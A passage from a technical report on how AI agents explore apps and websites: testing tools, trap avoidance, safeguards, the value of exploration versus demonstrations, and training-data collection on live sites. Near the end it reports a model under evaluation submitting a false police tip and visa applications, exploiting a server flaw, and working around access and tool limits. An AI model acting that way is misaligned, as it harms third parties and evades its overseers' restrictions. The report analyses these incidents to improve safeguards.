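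For an agent in a real account, coverage per action is the more useful measure, and Monkey does badly on it. *Modelling Android applications through static analysis and systematic exploratory testing* (2026) compares it with DroidGraph, a tool that plans its tests from a map of the app. DroidGraph needed 25 interactions to reach its highest coverage of an internet radio app, and Monkey needed 81. For a Git reference app, the figures were 71 and 496. Monkey matched DroidGraph's coverage in some apps, but only with far more interactions.

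Later comparisons differ on how good random input is. Yoon and colleagues ran each of five tools for two hours on each of 15 open-source apps, which had 239 activities in total.

| Tool | How it chooses | Activities reached | Crashes found |
|---|---|---|---|
| DroidAgent | Tasks it sets itself | 133 | 5 |
| Humanoid | Actions people tend to take | 107 | 4 |
| Monkey | At random | 101 | 4 |
| DroidBot | Untried controls first | 87 | 3 |
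| GPTDroid, rebuilt | A language model picks each action | 80 | 1 |

Monkey beat DroidBot here, unlike in the LLM-Explorer comparison described earlier. GPTDroid came last, although its developers had reported 75% activity coverage on 93 apps, about a third more than the best of ten other tools. Yoon and colleagues had to rebuild GPTDroid because its code was not available, and they replaced one component they could not retrain. The rebuild and the choice of apps may explain some of the difference. Both language-model testers ran on models from 2023 or earlier, so these results are weak evidence of what current models could do.

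The number of activities a tool reaches also doesn't show how much it does in them, which matters for side effects. DroidAgent used about 14 features per app on average and Humanoid about 7, because DroidAgent more often completed what it started. In the flashcard app AnkiDroid, both tools reached the account page, but Humanoid pressed Back, while DroidAgent signed in with the account it had been given and waited for the app to synchronize. The app could then have copied any test flashcards on the phone to the server.

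DroidAgent's reviews of its own work also focused on finishing the task. In one example, it appeared to have saved a flashcard in the wrong deck. A language model reviewing its progress flagged this and advised it to select the right deck before saving, but did not mention removing the misplaced card.

### Signing out and other traps

A tester that presses everything will eventually press something that ends the exploration. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021) call the resulting dead ends "exploration tarpits" in *VET*. In one test, a tool called Ape explored Microsoft's OneNote while signed in to an account. After about two minutes, it opened the account page and pressed "Sign Out". When OneNote asked for confirmation, Ape pressed "Cancel". The "OK" button was still untried, so Ape pressed "Sign Out" again and chose "OK". It could not sign back in and found only two new activities in the remaining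 58 minutes.

The confirmation dialog didn't stop Ape, which treated the dialog's two buttons as two more things to try. An exploring agent that aims for full coverage also has a reason to press both, even if it understands the warning.

Wang and colleagues ran the testing tools Ape, Monkey and a third tool on 16 popular apps, three times each for an hour. Their system, VET, found 131 stretches of the recorded runs in which a tool seemed to be stuck, lasting 27 minutes on average. The researchers identified the cause of 96.

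| Cause | Stretches |
|---|---|
| The tool signed out, or did something equivalent | 22 |
| It kept restarting the app or repeating the same actions | 20 |
| The app stopped responding, often after a tap on an advertisement | 13 |
| The network connection was off | 11 |
| The tool could not find its way off a screen | 8 |
| Other faults in the tools | 22 |

Signing out was the most common single cause. All 11 network failures involved Monkey, which can switch on airplane mode through Android's own controls. This side effect is outside the app under test, and on someone's everyday phone it would also stop calls and messages.

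VET searches a recording for places where the tool loses access to most of the app after a particular action, or spends a long time among a few screens. It then disables, in later runs, the control that the tool pressed just before the trouble began. If that isn't enough, VET restarts the app whenever a screen typical of the trap appears. With the same total testing time, this raised average code coverage by up to 4.4% for Ape, 15.3% for Monkey and 11.3% for the third tool.

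The method has drawbacks. *AURORA* (2024) notes that it often doubles testing time, because a tool has to run once to find the traps and again to avoid them. The tool also never explores what lies beyond a disabled control. VET can also misidentify traps. In Spotify, it treated a major function as a trap, and the third tool then covered less of the app.

VET poses a further problem for an exploring agent because it identifies which control to disable only after a tool has pressed it. That is acceptable for signing out of a test account but not for closing the owner's account. A developer could run the first pass in a disposable account and use the resulting list of controls in the real one. The list would still be incomplete, because VET detects only changes that hold up exploration and would miss a tool deleting an old note and carrying on.

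### Safeguards in testing practice

Choudhary and colleagues created a new emulator for every run and destroyed it afterwards, to keep one tool or app from affecting the next. Some tools do part of this themselves. Dynodroid can uninstall an app and delete its data. Neither method resets a server. Yoon and colleagues excluded three apps because the apps' functions depended heavily on remote servers that were hard to reset.

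Another safeguard is to keep the tool inside one app. A developer can do this in Monkey by naming the app's package, which is its identifier on Android:

```
adb shell monkey -p com.example.notes 500
```

This command sends 500 events to the notes app and blocks attempts to open other apps. Without the package name, Monkey may send events to any app on the device, which on a personal phone could include the owner's mail and banking apps. According to Android Developers, Monkey leaves the device in its last state after a normal run, so any settings it changed stay changed until someone restores them.

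A package limit does not restrict what the chosen app can do online. Choudhary and colleagues concluded that testing tools should block disruptive operations, such as sending emails from a valid account or making critical changes to a real social networking account. None of the tools they studied blocked such operations.

Google's Robo test relies on separate accounts instead. It runs on Google's own devices and is more methodical than Monkey, trying an app's controls in a repeatable order. When it can't identify the controls on a screen, it taps semi-random locations, much as Monkey does. Firebase, Google's service for app developers, warns them to use only credentials "for test accounts that are not associated with real users". If a developer supplies none, Robo test can sign in to many apps with a Google test account.

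The warning applies even to developers who never start a test by hand, because Robo test is built into the Play Console, where developers release their apps. When they upload a version for early testers, Robo test supplies results for the console's pre-launch report. If that version connects to the live server, the crawler's posts and orders will go there.

Robo test also accepts a list of controls never to press. Google Cloud's *gcloud beta firebase test android run*, a reference page for the command that starts a test, describes an "ignore" instruction that matches the internal names of controls. A developer could write:

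```
--robo-directives ignore:delete_=,ignore:send_button=
```

The first entry excludes every control whose name begins with "delete_", and the second excludes the send button. The tool matches these entries against internal names, so they work even if the button shows only an icon. But the developer has to know those names, and an entry fails if a redesign changes them. Firebase's *Robo scripts reference guide* lists other actions for scripted tests, including one that ignores all elements and one that ends the crawl.

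Some of Robo test's default settings would be poor choices on a personal phone. According to Google Cloud, the test device signs in to a preconfigured Google account and grants the app all runtime permissions before the test begins. Granting permissions in advance keeps the crawler from getting stuck at permission requests, but on a personal phone it would give the app access to things such as contacts, location and the microphone before the agent had pressed anything.

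Testers also cannot always rely on test accounts as a safeguard. Wang and colleagues skipped some apps because they could not keep a usable test account, and some services had disabled their accounts after a few experiments. A service could also disable the owner's account if an agent explores from it.

### State pollution between tests

When one test leaves behind something that changes the result of another, programmers call it state pollution. Suppose a developer has three tests for a notes app:

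- Test A creates a note and checks that it appears in the list.
- Test B checks that an empty app displays "No notes yet".
- Test C opens the first note in the list.

Test B passes if it runs first but fails after test A. Test C fails in an empty app but passes after test A. The app's code is the same each time, so a developer who sees only one order may look for a nonexistent fault or miss a real one.

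Testers can detect pollution by running each test alone and then in different orders. If a result changes, one test probably depends on another. The number of combinations grows quickly, with 20 tests already giving 20 × 19 = 380 ordered pairs, so testers often try a limited number of random orders. They will also miss any leftover that doesn't affect the result of an existing test.

They can instead compare the stored data before and after each test. This takes only one run per test and finds leftovers directly, but it needs access to the data. It also reports harmless differences, such as a new timestamp or a cached image, which someone has to filter out.

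An exploring agent has no fixed set of tests to reorder, so comparing data suits it better. Its developer could export the account's settings and a list of its records before and after the session, then compare them. If the account is in use, the comparison will also include changes the agent did not make, such as new mail or a colleague's edits. The agent's trajectory can help distinguish these from the agent's own changes, since it shows what the agent was doing when each record appeared.

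Clearing leftover data after every task can also limit what a tester can do. In one of Yoon and colleagues' examples, DroidAgent created an activity called "Gym Workout" in a diary app, opened its statistics in the next task, and searched for it by name in the task after that. Earlier tools often searched for things that did not exist and got only empty results. A reset after every task would have deleted the activity that the later tasks depended on.

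### Facebook's bots on real infrastructure

Testing in an empty app also misses faults that appear only when users interact. *WES* (Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues, 2020) reports that such faults made up as much as 25% of the most serious bugs in Facebook's live products. It describes a simulation called WW, in which bots send each other messages and friend requests through the same server code that real users rely on. Some bots learn to behave like scammers while others play their targets, and engineers use the results to find ways to hinder scammers.

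The company separates the bots from real users in several ways:

- Each bot acts through a test user, and Facebook's privacy controls separate these users from the public.
- The bots do not operate the website or app. They call internal code through a layer that determines what each bot may see and do.
- The company's systems distinguish bots from people, so that the bots' activity doesn't distort its statistics.

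The design also has to protect the platform from crashes and heavy loads that the bots might cause.

Ahlgren and colleagues distinguish an action, which may change the platform's state, from an observation, which cannot. Reading a message may mark it as read, so they split reading into an action that fetches the message and an observation of its contents. A bot can repeat the observation without further effect. By this definition, the agent in the mail app performed an action when it opened Priya's message.

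A bot that can only observe could in principle work with real users' data, because it is designed with no way to change anything. An agent that operates an ordinary screen cannot have the same guarantee, because the app fetches and displays a message in one step. The agent's developer would need access to the service's internals to separate fetching from displaying.

### Where the comparison breaks down

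Facebook could isolate its bots because it owned the servers, the code and the test accounts. Testers of smaller apps usually have similar control. They can build a version that connects to a test server, give each button a stable internal name and restore the database overnight. An exploring agent, however, normally works in another company's app, on a server that neither the agent's developer nor its user can reset.

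Testers also want the app to fail, because a crash is a useful result and nobody needs the test data. The same crash in a real account could destroy a half-written document. One crash in Yoon and colleagues' study occurred in the app for Wikimedia Commons, a public media library, when someone cancelled a picture upload partway through. A developer can repeat those steps to find the bug, but an ordinary user would mainly want to know what happened to the picture.

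A crash is also easy to detect, and the tools that Choudhary and colleagues tested could detect only crashes. An agent's errors are often much harder to notice. Shao and colleagues found that 65% of the agent applications they studied had a fault in how they checked progress, so an agent could continue or repeat itself after a step that had achieved nothing. A testing tool that presses "Create" five times in a row wastes a second, but an agent that does this in a project management app may leave five projects behind.

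On the other hand, an agent can interpret a button's label. Ape could not detect that "OK" would end its access to OneNote, and in 2021 Wang and colleagues considered it too difficult to rely on software that interprets what buttons mean. A current language model can recognize "Sign out" in almost any app and in many languages. It can also follow an instruction such as "do not contact anyone", which covers buttons that nobody thought to list.

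Language-model testers have already shown some limits of this ability. DroidAgent did comparatively badly in a notes app whose icons had no descriptions, reaching three of the app's eight activities, no more than Monkey did. When its reflector marked a task as successful, it was right only 72% of the time. *Think Outside the Box*, a paper on testing tasks that span several apps, still lists irreversible operations as a problem for testers based on language models. Newer models will make fewer of these mistakes, but an instruction works only if the agent recognizes that it applies.

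A developer can combine written instructions with the mechanical limits that testers use. If software between the agent and the app blocks clicks on "Close account", the agent cannot press that button even if it misreads the screen or decides that full coverage requires pressing it. The written instructions can then cover controls the developer did not know about.

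## Exploration compared with demonstrations, manuals and no preparation

A tester can learn something from an app that crashes and loses its data. The owner of an account benefits from exploration only if the agent then does its real tasks better. Suppose the agent will attempt N tasks in an application, and exploring first raises its success rate by Δ. Exploration is worthwhile if

N × Δ × V > K + H

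where V is the value of one more successful task, K is the cost of exploring and H is the expected harm from side effects. V should include any damage that a failed attempt would have done, because an agent without preparation makes its mistakes in the owner's account.

If Δ is zero, exploration is not worth even a small risk. It also has to do better than showing the agent a few tasks or giving it a manual, since the owner could have done either instead.

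### AppAgent's results from 2023

Zhang and colleagues tested AppAgent on 45 tasks in nine apps, including Gmail and Spotify. The agent ran on GPT-4, had up to ten steps per task, and could consult different kinds of notes.

| What the agent had | Success rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No notes, tapping by screen coordinates | 2.2% | 1 |
| No notes, tapping numbered controls | 48.9% | 22 |
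| Notes from its own exploration | 73.3% | 33 |
| Notes from watching people | 84.4% | 38 |
| A handwritten guide | 95.6% | 43 |

The agent completed 21 more tasks when the controls were numbered, and another 11 when it also had notes from exploring. Notes from watching people led to only five more completed tasks than notes from exploring. Treating the rows as independent samples gives a rough 95% interval of 5 to 44 percentage points for the gain from exploration, and −6 to 28 for the advantage of demonstrations over exploration, so demonstrations may have had no advantage.

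Zhang and colleagues also scored how close the agent's final screen was to the goal. The order reversed on this measure, with exploration averaging 5.1 and demonstrations 4.7.

Li and colleagues later ran AppAgent v2 on the same benchmark. It succeeded on 84.4% of the 45 tasks (about 38) after exploring alone and 93.3% (about 42) after exploration led by a person. The improved agent exploring alone therefore matched the original agent that had watched people. On a different set of 158 tasks, AppAgent v2 without any notes outperformed AutoDroid, an older agent that had a memory of each app, which suggests that improving an agent can matter more than preparing it.

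### A newer model with and without a guide

In September 2026, Lee and colleagues published a comparison using Gemini 3.5 Flash, a much more capable model than the original GPT-4. One version of their agent explored each app through the three fixed assignments described earlier and received the resulting guide during its tasks, while another received no guide. The table shows average success rates and standard deviations over three runs.

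| Benchmark | Without a guide | With a guide |
|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld, 116 tasks | 69.8% ± 2.6 | 66.7% ± 5.3 |
| B-MoCA, 119 tasks | 78.7% ± 1.8 | 76.2% ± 2.4 |
| MobileSafetyBench, 100 tasks | 75.7% ± 2.1 | 71.3% ± 2.3 |
| All 335 tasks | 74.7% ± 0.6 | 71.4% ± 3.3 |

The agent completed about 250 tasks without the guide and 239 with it. Results with the guide varied by about this much between runs, so the guide may have had no effect. But the guide is very unlikely to have produced a gain as large as the 24 points in the AppAgent study.

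Most of the drop on AndroidWorld came from Android's Settings app, where the average fell from 13 of 15 tasks to 10.3. Gemini probably already knew this app well. In Markor, a less common text editor, the guide raised the average from 4.7 to 5.3 of ten tasks. One of the guide's procedures explained how to create, save and check a note, which the agent often failed to do without help.

Many of the other apps, such as Chrome, Contacts and YouTube, were also familiar. The study therefore provides little evidence about software that a model has never encountered. It tested only one model and one way of exploring.

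Lee and colleagues gave every version of the agent some handwritten hints, including the one without a guide. The hints included where to find a particular filter in the photo editor Snapseed and a warning that the red "+" button in the notes app Joplin creates a new note instead of editing the open one. An agent is supposed to learn such things by exploring, so the hints may have hidden some of the benefit of exploration.

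The guide may also have made the agent less cautious. In 50 high-risk tasks, where the right response may be to refuse or ask for consent, the average safety score fell from 68.7% to 64.0%, and the agent carried out 22% of the tasks, up from 20%. These differences amount to only one or two tasks, but they suggest a guide should explain when not to use a procedure as well as how to follow it.

### Where exploration improved results

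Other recent studies found large gains:

| System and test | Model | Without exploration | With exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| *UI-KOBE*, AndroidWorld | Qwen3.5-4B | 58.6% | 70.7% |
| *UI-KOBE*, AndroidWorld | Qwen3.5-Plus | 66.8% | 77.6% |
| *UI-KOBE*, A3 (online phone apps) | Qwen3.5-4B | 26% | 61% |
| *UI-KOBE*, A3 | Qwen3.5-Plus | 52% | 78% |
| OSExpert, Tableau | Qwen-3-VL-8B | 0% | 25% |
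| OSExpert, MiniWord | Qwen-3-VL-8B | 0% | 37% |

UI-KOBE explores each app for 300 steps and builds a map with an average of 54 screens and 226 transitions. During a task, the agent finds its current screen on the map and chooses from the actions recorded there. It can also propose an action that is not on the map.

On AndroidWorld, Qwen3.5-Plus started at 66.8% and gained 10.8 points, while Gemini 3.5 Flash started at 69.8% and lost about three, so model strength cannot fully explain the difference. UI-KOBE explored more and shows the agent only the part of the map that applies to the current screen, whereas Lee and colleagues put the entire guide in the agent's instructions.

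However, UI-KOBE's gains may not all come from exploration. The system also keeps a record of progress and separates planning from tapping, which the models tested alone apparently did not do. GPT-5.4 helped build and check the maps, so the smallest model also benefited from the knowledge of a much larger one. In one task, the map also lacked the needed action, and the 4-billion-parameter model guessed wrong while two larger models recovered.

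Building a map cost $6.20 per app on average. With a gain of 12 percentage points in success rate, an agent would complete about 12 more of 100 later tasks, at roughly 50 cents per extra success. With only ten later tasks, it would complete about one more, at roughly $5. These figures leave out side effects, and a major redesign of the app could make part of the map useless.

The OSExpert tests include two unfamiliar programs, Tableau and MiniWord. Liu and colleagues built MiniWord themselves, so a model is less likely to know it than any other program in these studies. A larger agent running on GPT-5, without OSExpert's exploration, completed only 3% of the Tableau tasks and 2% of the MiniWord tasks.

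Exploration also helped in better-known programs, where an agent may recognize every button but not know the order in which to press them. On long tasks, the success rate of Qwen-3-VL-8B rose from 0% to 33% in the image editor GIMP and to 29% in LibreOffice.

OSExpert also includes a specially trained planner and a human-designed library of precise actions, such as tracing the outline of an object. Without the library, its success rates were still 23% in Tableau and 30% in MiniWord. But Liu and colleagues did not test the remaining components without exploration, so its exact contribution is unknown. Even with all its components, the agent failed most tasks.

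OSExpert also records functions it could not complete during exploration and stops early if a later task depends on one of them. In Tableau, this cut the average time per attempt from 75 to 28 seconds. Stopping early may also reduce side effects, because the agent doesn't go on to try random buttons in the owner's account, but the researchers measured only time. A recorded failure may also mean that the explorer was too weak rather than that the task was impossible.

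GUI-explorer shows how quickly such gains can become outdated. In 2025, Xie and colleagues reported that it succeeded on 53.7% of tasks in SPA-Bench, a collection of smartphone tasks, and 47.4% in AndroidWorld, a significant improvement over earlier agents. The agent used GPT-4o and needed no retraining for new apps. A year later, Qwen3.5-4B reached 58.6% on AndroidWorld without exploration. Earlier evidence that exploration helps may therefore not justify taking the same risk with a new model.

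### How an agent learns from demonstrations

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LearnAct*, describe a system that learns from one to three human demonstrations:

1. **Recording.** A person performs a task while the system saves the instruction, the screenshots and every action. A tap is at first only a pair of coordinates.
2. **Labeling.** A model examines the screen before and after each action and writes what the person did and why, such as tapping the "Settings" icon to reach the device configuration. It also notes details that later steps will need, such as a price.
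3. **Retrieval.** When the agent receives a new task, the system looks for recordings with similar instructions and shows the agent the closest ones.

To compare instructions, the system turns each into a list of numbers, called a vector, that represents its meaning. The similarity of instructions i and j is

sim(i, j) = (eᵢ · eⱼ) / (‖eᵢ‖ ‖eⱼ‖)

where eᵢ and eⱼ are their vectors. The value is higher when the vectors point in similar directions. "Archive the budget note" should therefore match a recording of someone archiving a shopping list better than one of someone changing the font.

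The researchers first measured how often the agent chose the same next action as a person, on 251 tasks in nine apps.

| Model | No demonstration | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 19.3% | 51.7% | 55.6% | 57.7% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 71.8% | 77.3% | 78.5% | 79.4% |
| UI-TARS-7B-SFT | 77.5% | 82.8% | 81.9% | 82.1% |

The first demonstration helped most. Gemini's large gain does not mean it could complete tasks. The tasks in the dataset average 13 steps. If every step had to match independently, an agent with 57.7% accuracy per step would complete a 13-step task less than once in 1,000 attempts. The researchers left Gemini 1.5 Pro with demonstrations out of their live test because it had completed so few tasks in preliminary trials.

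In the live test on 101 AndroidWorld tasks, UI-TARS-7B-SFT's success rate rose from 18.1% to 32.8% with one demonstration, and Qwen2-VL-7B's from 9.9% to 21.1%. People had recorded a demonstration for each of these tasks, so the closest match may often have shown the same kind of task with different details. The researchers had also trained both models on 2,001 separate tasks, which makes the demonstrations' effect harder to isolate.

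Gemini's accuracy was 51.7% when the system chose similar labeled recordings and 41.6% when they were chosen at random. A demonstration of archiving a note, for example, may teach an agent little about the billing page. Even an irrelevant recording can help, though, so some of the benefit seems to come from seeing how to format an action or proceed through a task, rather than from learning about a particular function.

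For UI-TARS-7B-SFT, one demonstration raised accuracy by 6.6 points when both its screens and its actions resembled those of the new task, and by 2.8 points when neither did. A small collection of demonstrations therefore helps less with tasks unlike the ones it covers. Demonstrations also average 13 steps, so covering the 226 transitions in an average UI-KOBE map would take at least 18 of them, even if people never repeated a step.

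An exploring agent can produce similar recordings without a person. The system in *Learning Reliable GUI Agents under Imperfect Priors* takes routes from its map of an app, then has a model write a task description and a summary of each step. This saves human labor, but the agent has to press the controls first.

### Manuals and videos

An agent can read a manual without changing anything in the application. *A Survey on (M)LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2025) separates knowledge retrieved from external sources, such as the internet, from what an agent learns by exploring an interface or studying past trajectories.

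The best available evidence for manuals comes from Zhang and colleagues, whose handwritten guide led to 43 successes in 45 tasks. They also had agents edit five flawed photos in Adobe Lightroom and asked people to rank the results. The average rank was 1.75 with a handwritten guide, 1.95 with notes from demonstrations and 2.30 with no notes, where lower is better. Five photos are too few for firm conclusions, and the researchers did not report results for an agent that had explored Lightroom on its own.

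But Zhang and colleagues wrote their guide for the agent and treated it as the best case. An ordinary manual may leave out icons its author considered obvious or describe a different version of the app, and many small apps have no manual.

Technical documentation can also help. For the main version of DroidTool, Lee and colleagues had experts describe how each app stores its data, then had a model use these documents to write tools that read and change the data directly. The success rate rose from 74.7% to 79.2%, and the average number of steps fell from 8.1 to 6.5. These results reflect new abilities as well as added knowledge, since the agent could now edit a database without using the screen. Doing so required deeper access to the phone than tapping and typing do.

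Videos can show an app in use without requiring the agent to press anything. *GUI-Xplore* (Sun and Zhao, 2025) provides recorded exploration videos and five kinds of tasks based on them. Its method extracts key frames from a video, works out the actions between them and builds a map of the app, which a language model then uses to answer questions. The paper reports a 10% improvement over existing methods in unfamiliar apps.

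One video could serve many agents, so any side effects of making it would occur only once. But these videos were recorded for research, and a tutorial on the web may skip steps, cut away before the result appears or hide the controls behind the presenter's face. Yu and colleagues' collection of instructional videos is general training data and does not show how well a single tutorial prepares an agent for a particular unfamiliar app.

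### Side effects and other costs

The four options differ in when changes happen and who makes them.

| Preparation | Changes before the first real task | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | The agent makes its mistakes during real tasks |
| Exploration | Anything the agent presses, including by mistake | The owner may not know what changed |
| Demonstrations | What the person chooses to do, plus any slips | Labor, private recordings and missing functions |
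| Manual or video | None in the owner's account | It may be outdated, incomplete or unavailable |

A person demonstrating the "Share" button can warn a colleague beforehand, choose an unimportant note and remove access afterwards. An exploring agent may share whichever note is at the top of the list with whoever the app suggests.

Someone demonstrating a task for an agent can record work they had to do anyway. If they already need to email a report, recording the process sends no extra email. A staged demonstration does send one, although the person knows about it. People can still press the wrong button, and the system may save the mistake as an example to follow.

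Recordings create a privacy problem because screenshots may show messages, names and bank balances. LearnAct's labels can make this worse by copying details from the screen into the agent's notes. The paper mentions remembering account details as one use for the labels, but those details could remain in the collection long after the task. Recording in a test account with invented data avoids most of the problem. The same precaution works for exploration, which otherwise exposes the owner's screens too.

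Demonstrations are also limited by what people know and can do. The original AndroidWorld benchmark has 116 tasks, but LearnAct left out 15 that human users found difficult. People also tend to demonstrate functions they use often. When AppAgent learns from a demonstration, it records only the controls the person presses. This keeps it away from irrelevant pages but leaves it with no notes on the other controls.

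### Dividing the work between a person and an agent

AppAgent v2 already allows either an agent or a person to lead exploration. Li and colleagues added the second option because the model sometimes misjudged unfamiliar apps and controls. A developer could also extend the agent's handover for passwords and payments to exploration and to other risky controls:

1. The agent reads the screens, follows links and presses controls that it expects to be safe.
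2. It lists controls that may contact people, spend money or delete data, along with any screens it could not reach.
3. A person demonstrates the important ones with test data or during real work, and explains effects that do not appear on the screen.
4. The agent adds these steps to its app document and explores any new screens that the person has opened.

The explanation in step 3 matters because a recording, like the agent's own screenshots, misses effects such as an email to the entire team.

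The handover in step 4 could help in an empty GitLab account. A person creates one test project, and the agent then explores the pages this makes available. The agent doesn't need permission to create projects, and the person knows which project to delete afterwards.

The list has to be short. In the earlier example of 2,000 controls, the check flagged 486. At 30 seconds each, demonstrating them all would take about four hours. The agent should group similar controls and ask only about those that could do serious harm. It can decide for itself whether to try a star or a sort menu.

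Liu and colleagues suggest a different division of work for OSExpert, in which human experts correct the skills that the agent failed to learn, but they did not use such corrections in their experiments. This division would direct human effort to difficult functions, which are not always the risky ones. Tracing an outline in GIMP is difficult but harmless in a test image, while deleting an account is risky but may take only two clicks.

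LearnAct proposes letting agents add their own successful runs to the demonstrations they learn from. An agent could start with a few recordings from its owner and learn more from each real task, without a separate exploration phase. It would learn rarely used functions slowly or never, but that may not matter to an owner who only wants help archiving notes and answering colleagues.

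## Agents exploring live websites to produce training data

Developers can use one agent's successful runs to train other models, including models that will never see the same application. To collect enough of these runs, they send agents to thousands of websites whose owners have not agreed to take part. Someone who lets an agent explore their own account can weigh the benefit against the risk, but a website's owner may not know that an agent has visited.

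### Turning exploration into training data

A trajectory is most useful for training when it comes with a description of the task it completes. A language model can invent tasks from a website's homepage, but it will miss what lies deeper in the site. Pahuja, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Explorer*, had an agent explore each site and work out the task along the way. (Their system is unrelated to the hovering method of the same name.) It uses GPT-4o in four roles:

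1. The proposer sees a site's homepage, suggests a general task and takes the first action. On Amazon, the task might be to find today's deals.
2. The refiner chooses each further action and rewrites the task to fit what the agent has found. After several steps, the Amazon task has become "proceed to checkout" for a particular Wi-Fi router at 36% off.
3. The summarizer reads the whole history of actions and screenshots and writes an overall task description.
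4. The verifier judges whether the run completed that task. The developers keep the run if it did.

Because the task follows from the agent's own clicks, it fits real limits such as which products are in stock. But nobody decides in advance that a run should reach a checkout page, and the check for success happens after the agent has acted, so it can't prevent side effects. The system produced 175,000 runs and kept 94,000. The other runs, about 81,000, also visited live websites but were not used in the final dataset.

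The retained runs cover 49,000 web addresses and average 7.7 steps. Sixty parallel processes collected everything in 50 hours, at a cost of $0.28 per successful run. Pahuja and colleagues give a cost of $0.85 for Mind2Web, a dataset recorded by people. The team trained two small models on about 30,000 of the runs.

They instructed the agent to stop at CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep out automated visitors) and other bot checks, login prompts and payment requests. They also filtered out sites with violent or explicit content. The stopping rule should prevent purchases and most changes to accounts, but a contact form or newsletter sign-up usually requires neither a login nor a payment. The runs they kept include about 62,000 typing actions, but this total does not separate typing in search boxes from typing in forms that send something to a person.

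Some of the sample tasks also involve lasting changes, such as starting a reservation for a rental truck, buying a sofa from IKEA, and saving an event and sharing it on Twitter. The agent should have stopped before paying or signing in, but it might already have added the sofa to a cart by then.

### Broad and deep collection

Other projects differ in how many sites they visit and how thoroughly they explore each one. OpenWebVoyager (He et al., 2024) has an agent attempt tasks on real websites, then trains it on the runs that another model judges successful. Pahuja and colleagues count 1,165 trajectories on 48 sites in its dataset. They object that a language model wrote the tasks without exploring the sites, so the tasks cannot reflect everything a site offers.

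*WebGym* (Bai, Taymanov and colleagues, 2026) contains a much larger set of 292,092 training tasks on 127,645 websites. The developers took tasks from ten existing collections instead of having an agent explore to find them. They had GPT-4o list the facts that a correct answer must contain, and they split complex tasks into simpler ones. For example, a request to find a piano concert and details about its performer also yields a task about the performer alone.

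Creating these tasks requires no clicks on the websites, but the agent then trains on them by reinforcement learning, attempting them on live sites and receiving a reward when it succeeds. Most tasks involve finding information, although in one of the paper's examples the agent has to put the item with the lowest unit price in a shopping cart. If a training run repeats such a task, each attempt could leave another abandoned cart.

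*AutoSurfer* explores one site in depth. Faisal, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSurfer*, want to train a separate small model for each website, so they need examples of nearly everything the site can do. Their system works as follows:

1. It takes a page from a queue, and a language model lists simple tasks that an agent could do there.
2. The model removes redundant, risky and unimportant tasks. It keeps all tasks that use fixed parts of the page, such as the search box, but samples only a few that depend on changing content, such as links to individual forums.
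3. The agent performs the remaining tasks. If it reaches a new page, that page joins the queue with a record of the route. If a menu opens, the model lists tasks for the newly visible items.
4. When at least three actions form a meaningful sequence, the model writes a longer task and scores how complete it is.
5. A web agent later performs each longer task again, with the recorded route as a hint. The system discards the task if the agent fails or needs more than 30 steps.

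The filter excludes logging in and out, creating or modifying accounts, and payments, but it allows some other lasting changes. In the paper's example, the agent opens a copy of Reddit, fills in a name and description, and presses "Create" to make a new forum. Step 5 repeats the task, so the site could end up with two new forums.

Real users of a live discussion site would see those forums. Faisal and colleagues were able to evaluate their method without a live site by using WebArena's copies of websites. A model trained on AutoSurfer's data completed 24.23% of tasks, compared with 19.59% for the best of the earlier methods tested, which included Explorer's. Systematic exploration therefore seems to produce better training data for a particular site.

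Go-Browse (Gandhi and Neubig, 2025) also collected its data on WebArena. It treats a site as a graph of pages and uses information from each run to start the next. It produced about 10,000 successful trajectories from 100 URLs. Any posts or orders it made stayed on WebArena's copies of the sites.

| Project | Where agents act | Sites | Runs or tasks | Bearing on side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
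| Explorer | Live websites | About 49,000 addresses | 175,000 runs, 94,000 kept | Agent told to halt at bot checks, logins and payments; other forms remain open |
| OpenWebVoyager | Live websites | 48 | 1,165 trajectories | Tasks written without exploring the sites |
| WebGym | Live websites | 127,645 | 292,092 tasks | Mostly information tasks, but at least one adds to a cart |
| AutoSurfer | WebArena's copies | One at a time | Up to 1,000 longer tasks per site | Logins, account changes and payments excluded; one example creates a forum |
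| Go-Browse | WebArena's copies | 100 addresses | About 10,000 successful runs | Researchers can reset the sites |

The WebGym row counts available tasks, not visits, and a training run may use some tasks many times and others never.

### Anthropic's account of unintended actions

Anthropic's October 9, 2026 report, which covers the false tip to the Philadelphia police, concerns evaluations and internal use of Claude, not an exploration phase. However, the model behind the tip was inventing its own tasks, much as Explorer's proposer does.

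Anthropic reports that, besides submitting a sensitive form, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its own tool for fetching pages. The company considers these cases much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September.

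The police learned of the tip on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The model had sent it 81 days earlier. In a statement carried by Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the department said that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families, and that companies must prevent their systems from submitting false information to law enforcement.

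A State Department spokesman told Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, that a model under test had also submitted visa applications. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports one application in May and 19 in August, none of which the government had processed when reviewers found them. If those figures are right, nobody noticed the problem in time to prevent it from recurring three months later.

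*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Anthropic is also changing Claude's training to discourage what it calls "persistence", working around a restriction instead of stopping. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that the incidents also prompted a White House reporting mandate.

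The police tip exposes a gap in the data collection safeguards. The form required no login or payment, so Explorer's halting rule would probably have allowed the submission. AutoSurfer's filter might have removed the task as "risky", but only if the language model predicted that submitting the form would lead to a police investigation. The workarounds point to another weakness, since an instruction to halt is of little use if the model treats the obstacle as part of the task.

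### What exploration costs site owners and their users

The Philadelphia and visa cases are documented false submissions by models under evaluation. Most other effects of large-scale exploration in the table below are inferred from the tasks and the size of the projects.

| Effect on a live site | Example | Documented or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| False enquiries and applications | The police tip and the visa applications | Documented, in evaluations |
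| Wasted staff time | Police searched their tip records for the false submission | Documented once; larger costs inferred |
| Spam | An agent tests the comment button under a stranger's post | Inferred |
| Fake sign-ups | An agent enters a plausible email address in a newsletter form | Inferred |
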